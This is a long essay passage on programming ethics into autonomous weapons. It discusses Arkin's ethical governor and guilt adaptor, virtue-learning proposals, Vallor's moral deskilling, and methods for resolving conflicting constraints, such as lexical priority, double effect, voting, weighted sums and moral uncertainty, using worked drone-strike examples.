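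Lawyers can reply that the rule makes no sense unless somebody weighs the two sides. According to Chatham House (2018), a London policy institute, an attacker who has identified the expected harm must give it a value or weight and balance that against the value of the advantage. This doesn't require a formula, because planners can estimate the number of deaths and leave the commander to judge whether the target justifies them. The French forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise treats damage estimates as support for a decision rather than a restrictive framework.

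Another reply, from philosophy, is that two things can be compared without a common unit. No unit measures both an army lorry and the lives of a hundred people in an apartment block, but the lives clearly matter more. A program could get such cases right with very crude categories.

In harder cases, even a thoughtful commander may be unable to say whether destroying a launcher is worth a family's lives. If the two were exactly equal in value, any small extra advantage would decide the matter. But if she learned that the strike would also destroy a crate of ammunition, she would probably be no closer to a decision. Some philosophers infer that the two are not equal and neither outweighs the other, so there is no correct number for software to use in comparing them. Others think she is only unsure of their true values, and that a crate of ammunition adds too little to settle the question.

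A consequentialist may answer that commanders already weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and that their choices imply an exchange rate between the two. A commander who would accept four deaths to destroy a launcher, but not ten, has valued it at between four and ten deaths, and writing the figure down lets other people criticise it. But the figure holds only for that launcher on that day, since she might refuse to accept even one death if the crew had abandoned it.

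A cautious designer could have the program approve strikes whose civilian harm is clearly small relative to the military advantage, block those whose harm is clearly excessive, and refer the rest to a person. Arkin's table is closer to this than a weighted sum is, because officers could decide its 20 cells one at a time without setting a general rate of exchange between harm and advantage. They would only need to add "refer" to the existing entries, "permitted" and "forbidden".

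## Encoding honour, restraint and other virtues

Virtue ethics is harder to turn into software than deontology or consequentialism. A deontologist can give an engineer a list of forbidden acts, and a consequentialist can name a quantity to maximise. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) says that in virtue ethics the best action is the one a virtuous person would perform. This definition is little help to a programmer who doesn't already know what such a person would do.

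George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, so the laws of war did not require Orwell to spare him. An engineer could copy the decision by banning attacks on anyone holding up his trousers, but the ban would not protect a man who was shaving, whom Orwell might have spared for the same reason.

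Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) write in *Autonomous Military Robotics* that virtue ethicists judge a person's character as good or bad, and treat acts as revealing that character. Virtues vary with a person's role. Good eyesight, for example, is a virtue in a rifleman. Lacking a conscience might help a hitman do his job, but it isn't a true virtue, because a true virtue also contributes to human flourishing. Many ethicists deny that anyone could write moral rules so clear that a person without virtue could apply them correctly. A machine that relied on rules would have to apply them correctly without having virtue.

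Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue in *The Virtuous Machine* that an add-on ethics module is unlikely to work, because Aristotle located virtue in the excellent use of all a person's faculties. They are writing about machines in general, but if they are right, a weapon is unlikely to acquire virtue from a separate component like the ethical governor.

Engineers still have a reason to try encoding virtues. A person with a virtue shows it reliably in many situations, and Govindarajulu and his co-authors suggest that robots with such traits might be easier to understand than robots that follow rules or maximise outcomes. For example, a commander who knows that a lieutenant is cautious can guess what he will do in a situation they have not discussed.

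### Four considerations above the law

The simplest approach is to keep the law as a minimum and add to it. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list four further considerations for a soldier or an autonomous weapon:

- **Honour.** Some lawful attacks would be dishonourable. The attacker can find a more honourable way to fight or abandon the attack.
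- **Effects after the war.** Lawful killings may create a new generation of enemies, and civilians may still need the infrastructure that an army destroys.
- **The soldier's dilemma.** Sometimes every choice leads to a poor outcome, and the decision becomes a matter of conscience.
- **Double intention.** The attacker should accept some cost to spare civilians, even when the law would not require it.

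Two of the paper's four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and DARPA funded the work. The team uses the list to evaluate weapons and scores these considerations as optional extras beyond legal compliance. Only honour comes directly from virtue ethics. Concern for what happens after the war is mostly consequentialist, and double intention combines more than one theory. But an officer of good character would probably consider all four.

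The team illustrates the soldier's dilemma with child soldiers. Attacking an openly hostile child may be legal, because soldiers have a right to defend themselves, but there may be an alternative. Suppose a boy of about twelve fires a rifle at a drone above a road. A soldier in the drone's place might have to shoot back to stay alive. The drone has no life to protect, so it can climb out of range. An engineer could write this as a prohibition on attacking anyone who may be a child unless a person is in danger. As with the cemetery, a slight suspicion that the target is a child should be enough for the software to apply the rule.

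If the boy is shooting at a patrol instead, soldiers could die if the drone withdraws. The prohibition no longer applies, and the paper offers no rule to replace it. Honour would be even harder to encode, because the paper neither defines it nor gives an example of a lawful but dishonourable attack. An engineer would need to know which facts make an attack dishonourable before building a system to detect them.

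### Simulated guilt

Another approach is to make the weapon more restrained after it has done harm. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) present a prototype that does this with a number representing guilt. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) explain that they chose guilt over shame because guilt concerns a particular act, while shame concerns the whole self. They don't suggest that the robot feels anything.

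The adaptor works in four steps:

1. Before an attack, the governor's collateral damage estimator predicts the harm. Afterwards, the robot assesses the actual harm using its sensors, reports from people on the ground and any other intelligence.
2. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to the robot's guilt. Criticism from operators can also add to it.
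3. Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When guilt passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission.
4. When guilt reaches the maximum, the adaptor switches off every weapon. The robot can still do reconnaissance.

The guilt value never falls during a mission. The weapons stay off until people review what happened, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility for doing so.

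In the team's simulated example, an uncrewed helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians or buildings. Ground forces then find that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot sees that it badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight:

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
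| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The two amounts of 1 mean that the harm was one level worse than predicted, "low" instead of "none". The adaptor multiplies the total of 77 by a factor for the importance of the mission, here 0.75, which gives 57.75, enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles and again kills more noncombatants than predicted. Its guilt value reaches the maximum of 100, and it loses the rest of its weapons.

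The team chose these values arbitrarily, so they don't show how a real weapon would behave, but the formula's structure has problems that better values would not fix. The scaling factor is 1 for a mission of low importance and 0.5 for one of high importance, so the same bombing would add only 38.5 points on a highly important mission. The helicopter could make the mistake twice, reach 77, and still have some weapons available. A decent soldier might think an important mission justified more risk, but would be unlikely to feel only half as guilty about an error.

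The robot's self-assessment also counts only harm it failed to predict. If the estimator correctly predicts that a strike on the rocket launcher will kill the family of four in the farmhouse, their deaths add no guilt. Many people would expect a good commander to be troubled by those deaths, even if she was right to order the strike.

A smaller problem is that standard computer arithmetic evaluates zero times infinity as "not a number", and a test of whether that value is greater than 100 always returns false. A weapon programmed with the literal formula would therefore never disarm itself when there were no friendly casualties. The prototype must have avoided this, since it did disarm.

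The adaptor also depends on someone finding the bodies. Ground forces were nearby in the simulation, but a drone far behind enemy lines might never receive information about whom it had killed. The adaptor has no effect if a drone destroys itself when it attacks, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, unless other drones receive its guilt score.

Arkin's team replies that a robot willing to "throw down one's arms" after an unexpected result is better than one without such a mechanism. That seems right, unless someone urgently needs the robot's protection when it disarms. But the adaptor only takes weapons away and so lacks part of what a conscience does, since guilt often leads people to make amends. The team planned to have reviews after missions that could add new prohibitions, but had not built that part.

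The team also admits that the robot has no direct model of compassion. It argues that a robot shows compassion anyway if it strictly obeys the laws of war, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. But they did not protect the man holding up his trousers, so a robot that only obeyed them would have been allowed to shoot him.

### Learning virtue from examples

Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice, which suggests that a machine might learn them too. In 2008, Lin, Abney and Bekey proposed a hybrid in which programmers would supply some rules and the robot would develop the rest of its character through machine learning. They rejected the idea of a generally altruistic robot because an army wants its weapons to kill some people. A virtuous military robot would be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies, and reliable at telling them apart, even in situations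 its programmers had not foreseen.

They compared Aristotle's account of habit with neural networks, which form general responses from many particular cases. One difficulty was that a network doesn't explain its choices. They suggested programming in the virtues from the top down as well, so that the software could evaluate the learned behaviour and give reasons for it. They thought the learning methods of 2008 were too crude for moral education. Current AI can learn much subtler patterns of conduct, but its choices are still hard to explain.

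Lin and colleagues recommended that, for the foreseeable future, the robot be given a "virtuous partial character" and kept out of situations that this character could not handle. They expected this to mean programming in the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a substitute for full morality. Their virtuous robot would therefore start out very similar to Arkin's governor.

Govindarajulu and colleagues tried to state precisely what learning a virtue would involve. They started from a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. People can use the word "water" correctly without knowing its chemistry, because they can point to water. Zagzebski thinks people learn what "honest" means in a similar way, by pointing to honest people, whom they identify through admiration. In simplified form, the logical version has five definitions:

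- A learner **admires** another agent's action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action's total utility is above zero.
- An agent becomes an **exemplar** for the learner after causing admiration a set number of times, *n*.
- A **trait** is a pair consisting of a kind of situation and a kind of action. The software infers it by generalising from several cases.
- The learner **adopts** a trait if it believes that an exemplar has it. From then on, it performs the action whenever the situation arises.
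- A **virtue** is a trait that at least *n* virtuous agents have, and a virtuous agent is one whom at least *n* others regard as an exemplar.

The team tested this in a simulated market, where one agent watches another truthfully describe two items for sale, one new and one old. The programmers have already told the watching agent that the seller is an exemplar, so the test does not cover finding someone to admire. When asked about a different item, the watching agent answers truthfully after 3.6 seconds of computation. It has learned from two examples, whereas most machine learning needs many.

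But the agent has learned a limited kind of honesty. The trait it inferred is to state something if it believes that the statement is true and that making it has positive utility. The trait doesn't apply when the agent calculates that the truth would do more harm than good. It therefore depends on the utilities, and the paper leaves open where they should come from. Admiration depends on them too, so this version of virtue ethics rests on a consequentialist calculation.

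The definitions also let the learner pick up bad habits. Suppose a drone learns from a sergeant it admires for pulling wounded soldiers out of danger. If the sergeant also routinely fires without double-checking the target, the drone adopts that trait too, because the definition of learning doesn't require the trait itself to be admirable. The drone may also generalise too broadly. If the sergeant fires on two machine-gun crews and the drone's records omit the fact that neither was surrendering, it may learn to fire on every machine-gun crew. The paper calls the work "embryonic" and lists uncertainty and more realistic cases among the problems still to be handled.

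In Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Don Howard argues for applying this kind of learning to weapons. He accepts most of Arkin's argument for autonomous weapons, but agrees with critics that no one can write a rule for every situation. He would keep Arkin's rules and add neural networks that acquire moral habits, much as children do.

Arkin himself has objected that because people can't see how a network reaches a decision, the robot could not justify its choice and operators could not reliably predict it. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they make up their justifications afterwards, when someone asks for them. One reason to demand more from robots is that an army may use thousands of copies of the same network. If one copy misjudges a situation, the others will misjudge it too, perhaps on the same day,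 whereas soldiers will make different mistakes.

Howard also answers the objection that people disagree about which morality to teach. He values moral diversity among robots in general, and says that in war there is already wide agreement on international law. This is a good answer for legal questions, but Arkin's rules were already meant to cover those. Virtue was supposed to help decide what honour requires and when to spare a lawful target, and states have not agreed on either.

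### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, would object even to a weapon that had learned to behave exactly like a virtuous soldier, because they think a machine cannot act for reasons. Acting for a reason requires something like a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act, and they hold that machines have no such attitudes.

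They support this by imagining two soldiers. One is a racist who goes to war because he wants to kill members of a particular group. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Even if both kill only lawful targets, it seems wrong to choose them for the job. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, since it may do the right thing but never because it is right. Armies recruit some sociopaths by accident, but deploying autonomous weapons widely would be more like recruiting sociopaths as a matter of policy.

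Purves and colleagues think the objection always counts against using such weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. For example, a landmine that could recognise soldiers would be open to the objection, unlike an ordinary mine, because it would choose whom to kill. But it might still be an improvement, since ordinary mines kill soldiers and civilians alike.

The usual reply is that constraints need only produce the right conduct. If a drone holds its fire, the boy on the road survives whether or not the drone has a reason to spare him. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) contends that near-future autonomous weapons will inherit their goals from people and can malfunction but not commit war crimes. It quotes the ethicist George Lucas, who treats morality as a property "of the system as a whole", including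 the people. MacIntosh (2017) similarly compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle, since in both cases the sender deputises an agent they don't directly control.

This reply works best when people had a reason that applies to the particular case. If an officer adds a ban on attacking children because children deserve protection, her reason explains why the drone spares the boy. But if she tells the drone to attack any armed man in a valley, she has a reason for the order but not for attacking the particular man it finds. A deputised soldier who found the man could supply that reason, but Purves and his co-authors would say the drone cannot.

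Another reply is that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Whether that follows depends on how much worse a wrong reason is than no reason. Suppose soldiers act for the right reason 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. If a right reason counts as +1, no reason as 0 and a wrong reason as −*w*, the soldiers average 0.9 − 0.1*w* and the machine scores 0, so the machine does better only if *w* is more than 9. Someone who thinks killing from hatred is that much worse may prefer the machine, though many would refuse to average reasons this way. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the claim that the lack of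 right reasons makes these weapons impermissible in principle.

Neither reply shows that a machine can be virtuous. Aristotle required a virtuous person to know what she is doing, to choose the act for its own sake, and to act from a firm character. An engineer who gives up on making a virtuous machine can still usefully aim for a weapon that does what a virtuous person would do in as many situations as possible. The weapon will still meet situations that nobody foresaw, and then much depends on the judgement of whoever deployed it.

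### Virtue in the commander

Some philosophers are therefore more concerned about the character of the people who use these weapons. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance and later by seeing for themselves what a situation requires. Soldiers likewise learn restraint by making decisions about force. If machines make those decisions, soldiers may lose the skill, even when the machines decide well.

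Keeping a person in a supervisory role might not prevent this. The supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to veto an attack or be watching dozens of drones at once. A person also needs experience making similar decisions to overrule one competently, and automation removes the chance to get it. Shannon Vallor doubts that the programmers could acquire the skill instead, because reading about ethics and the laws of war doesn't give anyone practice.

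She thinks the loss would matter beyond the battlefield. Ideals such as courage and compassion help distinguish soldiers from mercenaries, restrain both sides, and let societies welcome their soldiers home. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference or hostility that many Vietnam veterans met. This shows that public regard for soldiers can collapse, though the unpopularity of the Vietnam War surely explains much of the difference.

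Vallor supports her prediction mainly by comparison with other jobs, such as machining and nursing, and accepts that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question. Computers have also freed many workers to do more skilled work. Howard observes that operators of remotely piloted drones often watch a target for hours and come to know the person's family, and that they report high rates of combat stress. Distance from the battlefield evidently doesn't have to dull moral attention, but an autonomous drone would take over the watching as well as the shooting.

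Vallor would limit automation to situations in which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate. Shooting down incoming missiles might qualify, but deciding what to do about the boy on the road probably would not. She would also use AI to help soldiers develop moral skill, for instance by pointing out morally important features of the battlefield or showing them how their habits compare with military ideals.

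A project at the US Military Academy in West Point has begun trying something similar. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes training software that three cadets developed with the company Perceptronics Solutions. The cadets asked what a commander needs in order to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that US policy requires. They divided a commander's moral agency into four parts: understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. Understanding, for example, includes knowing what the weapon can and cannot do.

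Cadets in a philosophy course, PY201, use the software to play tactical decision games, in which they decide how to combine autonomous weapons with human teams. A Bayesian model, which revises probabilities as new information arrives, then gives each course of action an "ethical score". For example, suppose the model puts the probability that a strike is lawful at 90%, and a scout then reports children's bicycles outside the building. If scouts see bicycles at 10% of lawful targets and 60% of unlawful ones, the probability falls to (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 60%. The software also identifies which facts affected the score most and uses them to coach the cadet.

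Despite its name, the score measures only the model's confidence that an action complies with the law of armed conflict. A cadet who shot the man holding up his trousers could get a perfect score. Any training in virtue has to come from the discussion afterwards, in which instructors ask cadets to explain their reasoning. Vallor also doubted that simulations could carry enough moral weight to produce real virtue. The academy's public affairs office published the article, which quotes an instructor's praise for the software but gives no data on whether cadets make better decisions after using it.

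One of the exercises, the "tension table", depends less on the score. A cadet breaks an operation into smaller tasks and assigns each to the autonomous weapon, a human team or the commander. On the road where the boy appeared, she might assign surveillance to the drone. If she knows the drone cannot reliably tell a twelve-year-old from a small adult, she should assign the decision to fire to a person.

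## Choosing a rule for conflicts between constraints

A weapon's software might include a ban on endangering hospitals, an estimate of how many people each attack would kill or save, and a duty to take care. Even if engineers write all three well, the three can lead to different choices of attack, so the software needs a further rule to settle the conflict.

An invented case shows how much depends on that rule. A rocket launcher stands beside a clinic and will kill four people if it survives. A drone has three ways to attack it:

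| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths from the attack | Risk to the clinic | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack with a large bomb | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.9 |
| B: attack with a small missile | 0.6 | 0.2 | None | 1.8 |
| C: give a warning, take a closer look, then attack | 0.5 | 0.05 | None | 2.05 |

The last column adds the deaths from the attack to those the launcher would cause if it survived. For A, the total is 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. If the drone holds fire, it is 4.

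A program that minimises deaths picks A. If it must first rule out any attack that endangers the clinic, it picks B. A program that chooses the most careful option picks C, because a careful commander would warn people and check the target again. The ban on endangering the clinic is stricter than the law, which forbids attacking a working clinic but not every attack that might damage one by accident. The ban would probably come from the rules of engagement.

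### Ranking the considerations

Lexical priority ranks the constraints and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters are the same. Arkin's ethical governor is an example, since it checks its prohibitions before it estimates harm. The drone picks B if the ban on endangering the clinic comes first and deaths second, C if the ban comes first and care second, and A if deaths come first.

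When published designs rank one type of ethical theory above another, they usually put rules first. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 12 designs that combined types of theory. Six, including Arkin's, put rules above consequences, one did the reverse, and five had no dominant theory.

Ranking works best when people need to rely on a limit. The clinic's staff would know that no number of lives saved elsewhere could make the drone choose A. Ranking also doesn't require the designers to measure deaths and broken rules on a common scale.

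Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured what a ranking can cost, using a simulated rescue vehicle instead of a weapon. The vehicle had orders to save one particular victim before a deadline and could stop for others on the way. Entering a hazard zone broke a rule. They ran five programs on the same 1,000 random maps, with these results when hazards did not slow the vehicle down:

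| What the program follows | Completed the assigned rescue |
|---|---|
| Orders only | 100% |
| Utility, mainly the number of people saved | 63.3% |
| The hazard ban, then orders | 81.1% |
| The hazard ban, then utility | 50.7% |
| The hazard ban, then orders, then utility | 81.1% |

Obeying the ban prevented 19 of every 100 assigned rescues. The program that ranked utility directly below the ban completed far fewer assigned rescues, because it kept leaving the assigned victim for someone nearer. The program that ranked orders below the ban but above utility avoided this and also saved more people overall, an average of 1.54 per map against 1.36. But Muñoz-Avila and colleagues allowed this program only one extra rescue per mission and set no such limit for the other, so the limit may explain part of the difference.

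When hazards did slow the vehicle down, obeying the ban did not reduce rescues, because breaking it would not have helped. The program that obeyed the ban completed 81.3% of assigned rescues, compared with 72.6% for the program that followed only orders.

One weakness of lexical priority is that a tiny difference in a higher-ranked consideration outweighs everything below it. If C's total were 1.81 deaths instead of 2.05, the drone would still pick B, even though C is more careful and would cause only 0.01 more deaths. A designer could treat small differences as ties, but then the choices can go in a circle. Suppose three plans cause 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 deaths, each more careful than the last, and any difference below 0.3 counts as a tie. The drone would prefer the second plan to the first and the third to the second because they are more careful, but it would prefer the first to the third because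 it causes fewer deaths.

A ban on risk also needs a cut-off, because almost any attack near a clinic has a tiny chance of hitting it. A limit of 5% per attack would permit ten attacks at 4% each, which together have a 34% chance of hitting the clinic at least once.

### When every option breaks a rule

Suppose the crew moves the launcher closer to the clinic, and the risks become 10%, 6% and 3%. If the ban covers all of these risks, it rules out every attack. A program like Arkin's governor would hold fire, with four expected deaths as a result. The rescue programs had the opposite default, so the vehicle continued its original task if no alternative was better under the rules. A weapon with that default would carry out whatever attack it had been ordered to make.

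*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that searches for the least objectionable plan. The people responsible for the system rank the moral theories and may give several the same rank. The planner then assesses each possible outcome of each plan in hindsight. A plan is open to a fair objection if, according to some theory, another plan could have turned out better and was expected to. The objection doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory favoured the plan being assessed. The planner weights the objections by the probability of each outcome and adds them up to get the plan's "non-acceptability".

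Their simplest example is a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, people can object that it gave up the chance to save lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, they have no fair objection, because the gamble was reasonable when the company took it.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. When the planner considered only Hal's and Carla's interests, it chose to steal, with a non-acceptability score of 0.109. When the researchers added an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally with those interests, it still chose to steal, but the score rose to 0.237. Some other planners would return no solution when every plan breaks a principle. This planner always returns a plan, which is useful to Hal, but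 a weapon that did the same would always attack unless "hold fire" were one of its available plans.

They also describe how a machine that puts morality first can fail. An investment program, for example, might give to charity until the business is bankrupt. They propose giving the machine a fixed budget for acting morally. A drone that ranked care above everything else could fail in the same way, by taking another look again and again until the launcher fired. Its designer could limit it to two looks.

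### Letting a ban give way

Threshold deontologists think a prohibition holds until breaking it would do enough good. The best permitted option is B, and the prohibited option, A, would save 0.9 more lives. If that is enough to override the prohibition, the drone picks A. Otherwise it picks B.

This seems most reasonable when the stakes are very high. If the launcher threatened 400 people instead of four, A would lead to 40.5 expected deaths and B to 160.2. Few people would accept almost 120 more expected deaths to avoid a 10% risk to a clinic.

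The difficulty is choosing the threshold, since no theory specifies what it should be. Philosophers who defend thresholds often have catastrophes in mind, but they are usually discussing the deliberate killing of innocent people. A much lower threshold might be justified for a one-in-ten chance of accidental damage.

The designer must also decide what to compare A with. A saves 0.9 lives compared with B but 3.1 compared with holding fire, so a threshold of two lives forbids A on the first comparison and allows it on the second. The result also depends on the period over which lives saved are counted. Ten such attacks would save nine lives compared with B, so a threshold of five forbids each attack but permits the ten together. A threshold also gives commanders a reason to exaggerate the number of people at risk. If an officer enters eight instead of four, the apparent benefit of choosing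 A over B rises from 0.9 to 2.1 lives.

### Double effect, clause by clause

Double effect combines parts of deontology and consequentialism in a single test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own life and use no more force than necessary. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote most of the doctrine in a logic that a computer can check. Their version has five clauses:

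| Clause | What it requires | Option A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The act is not forbidden in itself | Passes, unless the rules of engagement ban endangering the clinic |
| 2 | The good exceeds the harm by more than a set amount | Prevents 3.6 expected deaths and causes 0.5, a net gain of 3.1 |
| 3 | The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones | Passes if the aim is only to destroy the launcher |
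| 4 | The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | Passes, since the attack would work just as well with no civilians nearby |
| 5 | The agent would rather not have to do it | Not checked, because the formal version omits this clause |

B and C have net gains of 2.2 and 1.95, so they also pass if the set amount is below 1.95. Double effect then permits all three attacks, or only B and C if the ban applies. The drone still needs another rule to choose among the permissible attacks.

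Clause 4 is the hardest to program. The software deletes every statement about the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested this on two problems in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. Switching still saves the two after the software deletes the statements about that person, so the death is a side effect. In the second, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. If the software deletes the statements about that person, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means. The program approved the switch and rejected the push, and each step they timed took about a second or less.

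The same test would reject a plan to bomb the clinic so that the launcher's crew would leave to help the wounded, because the crew would stay at the launcher if the clinic weren't there.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect". One problem is that the result can depend on how a bad effect is worded. If a programmer records the effect as "the launcher's explosion kills a passer-by", the software deletes every statement about both the launcher and the passer-by. It can then no longer infer that the launcher is destroyed, and may wrongly classify the death as a means. The attack would have passed if the programmer had written "a passer-by is dead".

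Philosophers have a similar difficulty, called the problem of closeness. If a pilot bombs a clinic because a launcher is inside, it is unclear whether he intends to destroy the clinic or only the launcher. In experiments cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they think it is bad. If annotators label the intended effects for the software, their labels could therefore reflect their moral opinions.

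The formal version also can't represent uncertainty. The figures in clause 2 are averages that someone has to work out beforehand, and clause 4 requires a yes or no on whether the attack will damage the clinic, so it can't take a 10% chance as input. *Strength Factors* (2017), a follow-up, develops a way to handle uncertainty in this kind of logic.

Testing a weapon against clause 3 requires knowing its intentions. Imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs, so it fails the test even though both cars did the same thing. Nobody can check the intentions of a system whose inner workings are hidden. Engineers could ask it to report its aims, but then they would be relying on its honesty.

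### Double intention

Michael Walzer thought double effect was too lenient on soldiers, because an attacker can sincerely want no civilians to die and still do nothing to protect them. His principle of double intention also requires the attacker to make sacrifices to spare civilians, and it is the best argument for C. The drone might be shot down while it warns people and takes a closer look, but reducing the expected civilian deaths from 0.5 to 0.05 is well worth losing a drone.

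However, C also leaves the launcher a 50% chance of surviving, and it matters who the four people are. If they are the attacker's own soldiers, they accept danger under C for the sake of civilians, which is what Walzer had in mind. If they are civilians in a town, C protects the people near the clinic by putting other civilians at greater risk. Double intention gives no clear reason to do that, and A or B might be better. The drone therefore needs information about who would be put at risk by its caution, which the table of options doesn't include.

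### Giving each theory a vote

Suppose the drone gives one vote each to minimising deaths, to the ban followed by minimising deaths, and to care. A, B and C then tie with one vote each.

Other voting methods break the tie, but they pick different winners, so the choice of method would in effect decide the attack. If the options compete in pairs, B wins. It beats A because two of the three voters rank it higher, and it beats C because minimising deaths favours B with or without the ban. If each voter can approve every acceptable option, and the ban approves any option that spares the clinic, C wins with two approvals.

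The drone could also pick at random. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, lists this as one way an autonomous system could make a moral decision, since it may be better not to choose deliberately between two wrongs. But she thinks nobody could then be held responsible or accountable for the result. Kolker and colleagues exclude random plans from their planner, arguing that randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions.

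Voting is most useful when theories can rank the options but can't measure how much better one is than another. The designer can also give more votes to a theory that seems more likely to be true. But a theory with 51% of the votes always wins, even when it rates the options as nearly equal and the other theories rate its choice as disastrous. Kolker and colleagues describe a system by Ecoffet and Lehman that gives each theory a limited number of votes to use over a series of decisions. A theory's votes can then be saved for the decisions that are most important under that theory. This would help a drone that makes many decisions, but not one that destroys itself in its first attack.

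### Adding up weighted scores

A weighted sum takes account of how much better one option is than another. The designer first puts each consideration on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Rule score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Care score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The outcome scores come from the expected deaths. The lowest total gets 1, the highest gets 0, and B gets (2.05 − 1.8) / (2.05 − 0.9) = 0.22. The care scores are simply a judgement. The drone picks the highest weighted total:

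| Weights on outcome, rule and care | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.4, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | B |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | C |

None of these sets of weights is obviously unreasonable, and each leads to a different attack. Akay and colleagues proposed having software calculate the weights automatically, but their formulas also led to different choices of scenario.

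Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the designer adds "hold fire", with four expected deaths and full marks for rule and care. The outcome scale must then extend to four deaths, so B's outcome score rises to 0.71 and C's to 0.63. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A still scores 0.60, but B and C now score 0.78 each, with C ahead in the third decimal place. "Hold fire" comes last with 0.40, but adding it moves A from first to third. The designer could prevent this by fixing the scale in advance, for instance at one point per life.

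Weighted sums work best for considerations that people are willing to trade, such as fuel against flight time, but work badly for bans, because a high enough outcome score can outweigh a ban. Even harms of a similar kind can be hard to add. Kolker and colleagues point out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which most people would not accept.

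A designer can imitate a ranking by making the penalties very unequal. Nallur describes a robot that Vanderelst and Winfield built to follow Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, with the largest penalty for breaking the first law and the smallest for breaking the third. He calls its sense of ethics "extremely fragile" because a typing error in the code could reverse its priorities. If someone typed 100 instead of 10,000 as the penalty for endangering the clinic, the program would still run normally, and people might not notice the mistake until the clinic was damaged.

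### Acting under moral uncertainty

The designer might have no fixed view about which theory is correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that such a person should treat the theories much like uncertain facts. Each theory gets a credence, which is the probability that it is true, and says how choiceworthy each option is, meaning how strong the moral reasons for it are. The person then picks the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

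expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum of (credence in each theory × the option's choiceworthiness on that theory)

Suppose a commander is 90% sure that only the number of deaths matters. She gives the other 10% to a theory on which deaths matter too, but endangering the clinic is as bad as ten more deaths. The expected choiceworthiness of A is −0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −1.9, and that of B is −1.8, so she should pick B. She thinks the ban on endangering the clinic is probably wrong, but if it is right, breaking it would be so bad that the risk isn't worth taking.

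MacAskill and colleagues object to the alternative of following whichever theory seems most likely, because the choice would then depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the commander has 60% credence in minimising harm and 40% in the ban, so she picks A. Then she realises that there are two versions of minimising harm, which differ over how to count minor injuries, and gives each 30%. Both still favour A, but the ban is now her most likely theory, so under this rule she should switch to B even though nothing relevant to the attack has changed.

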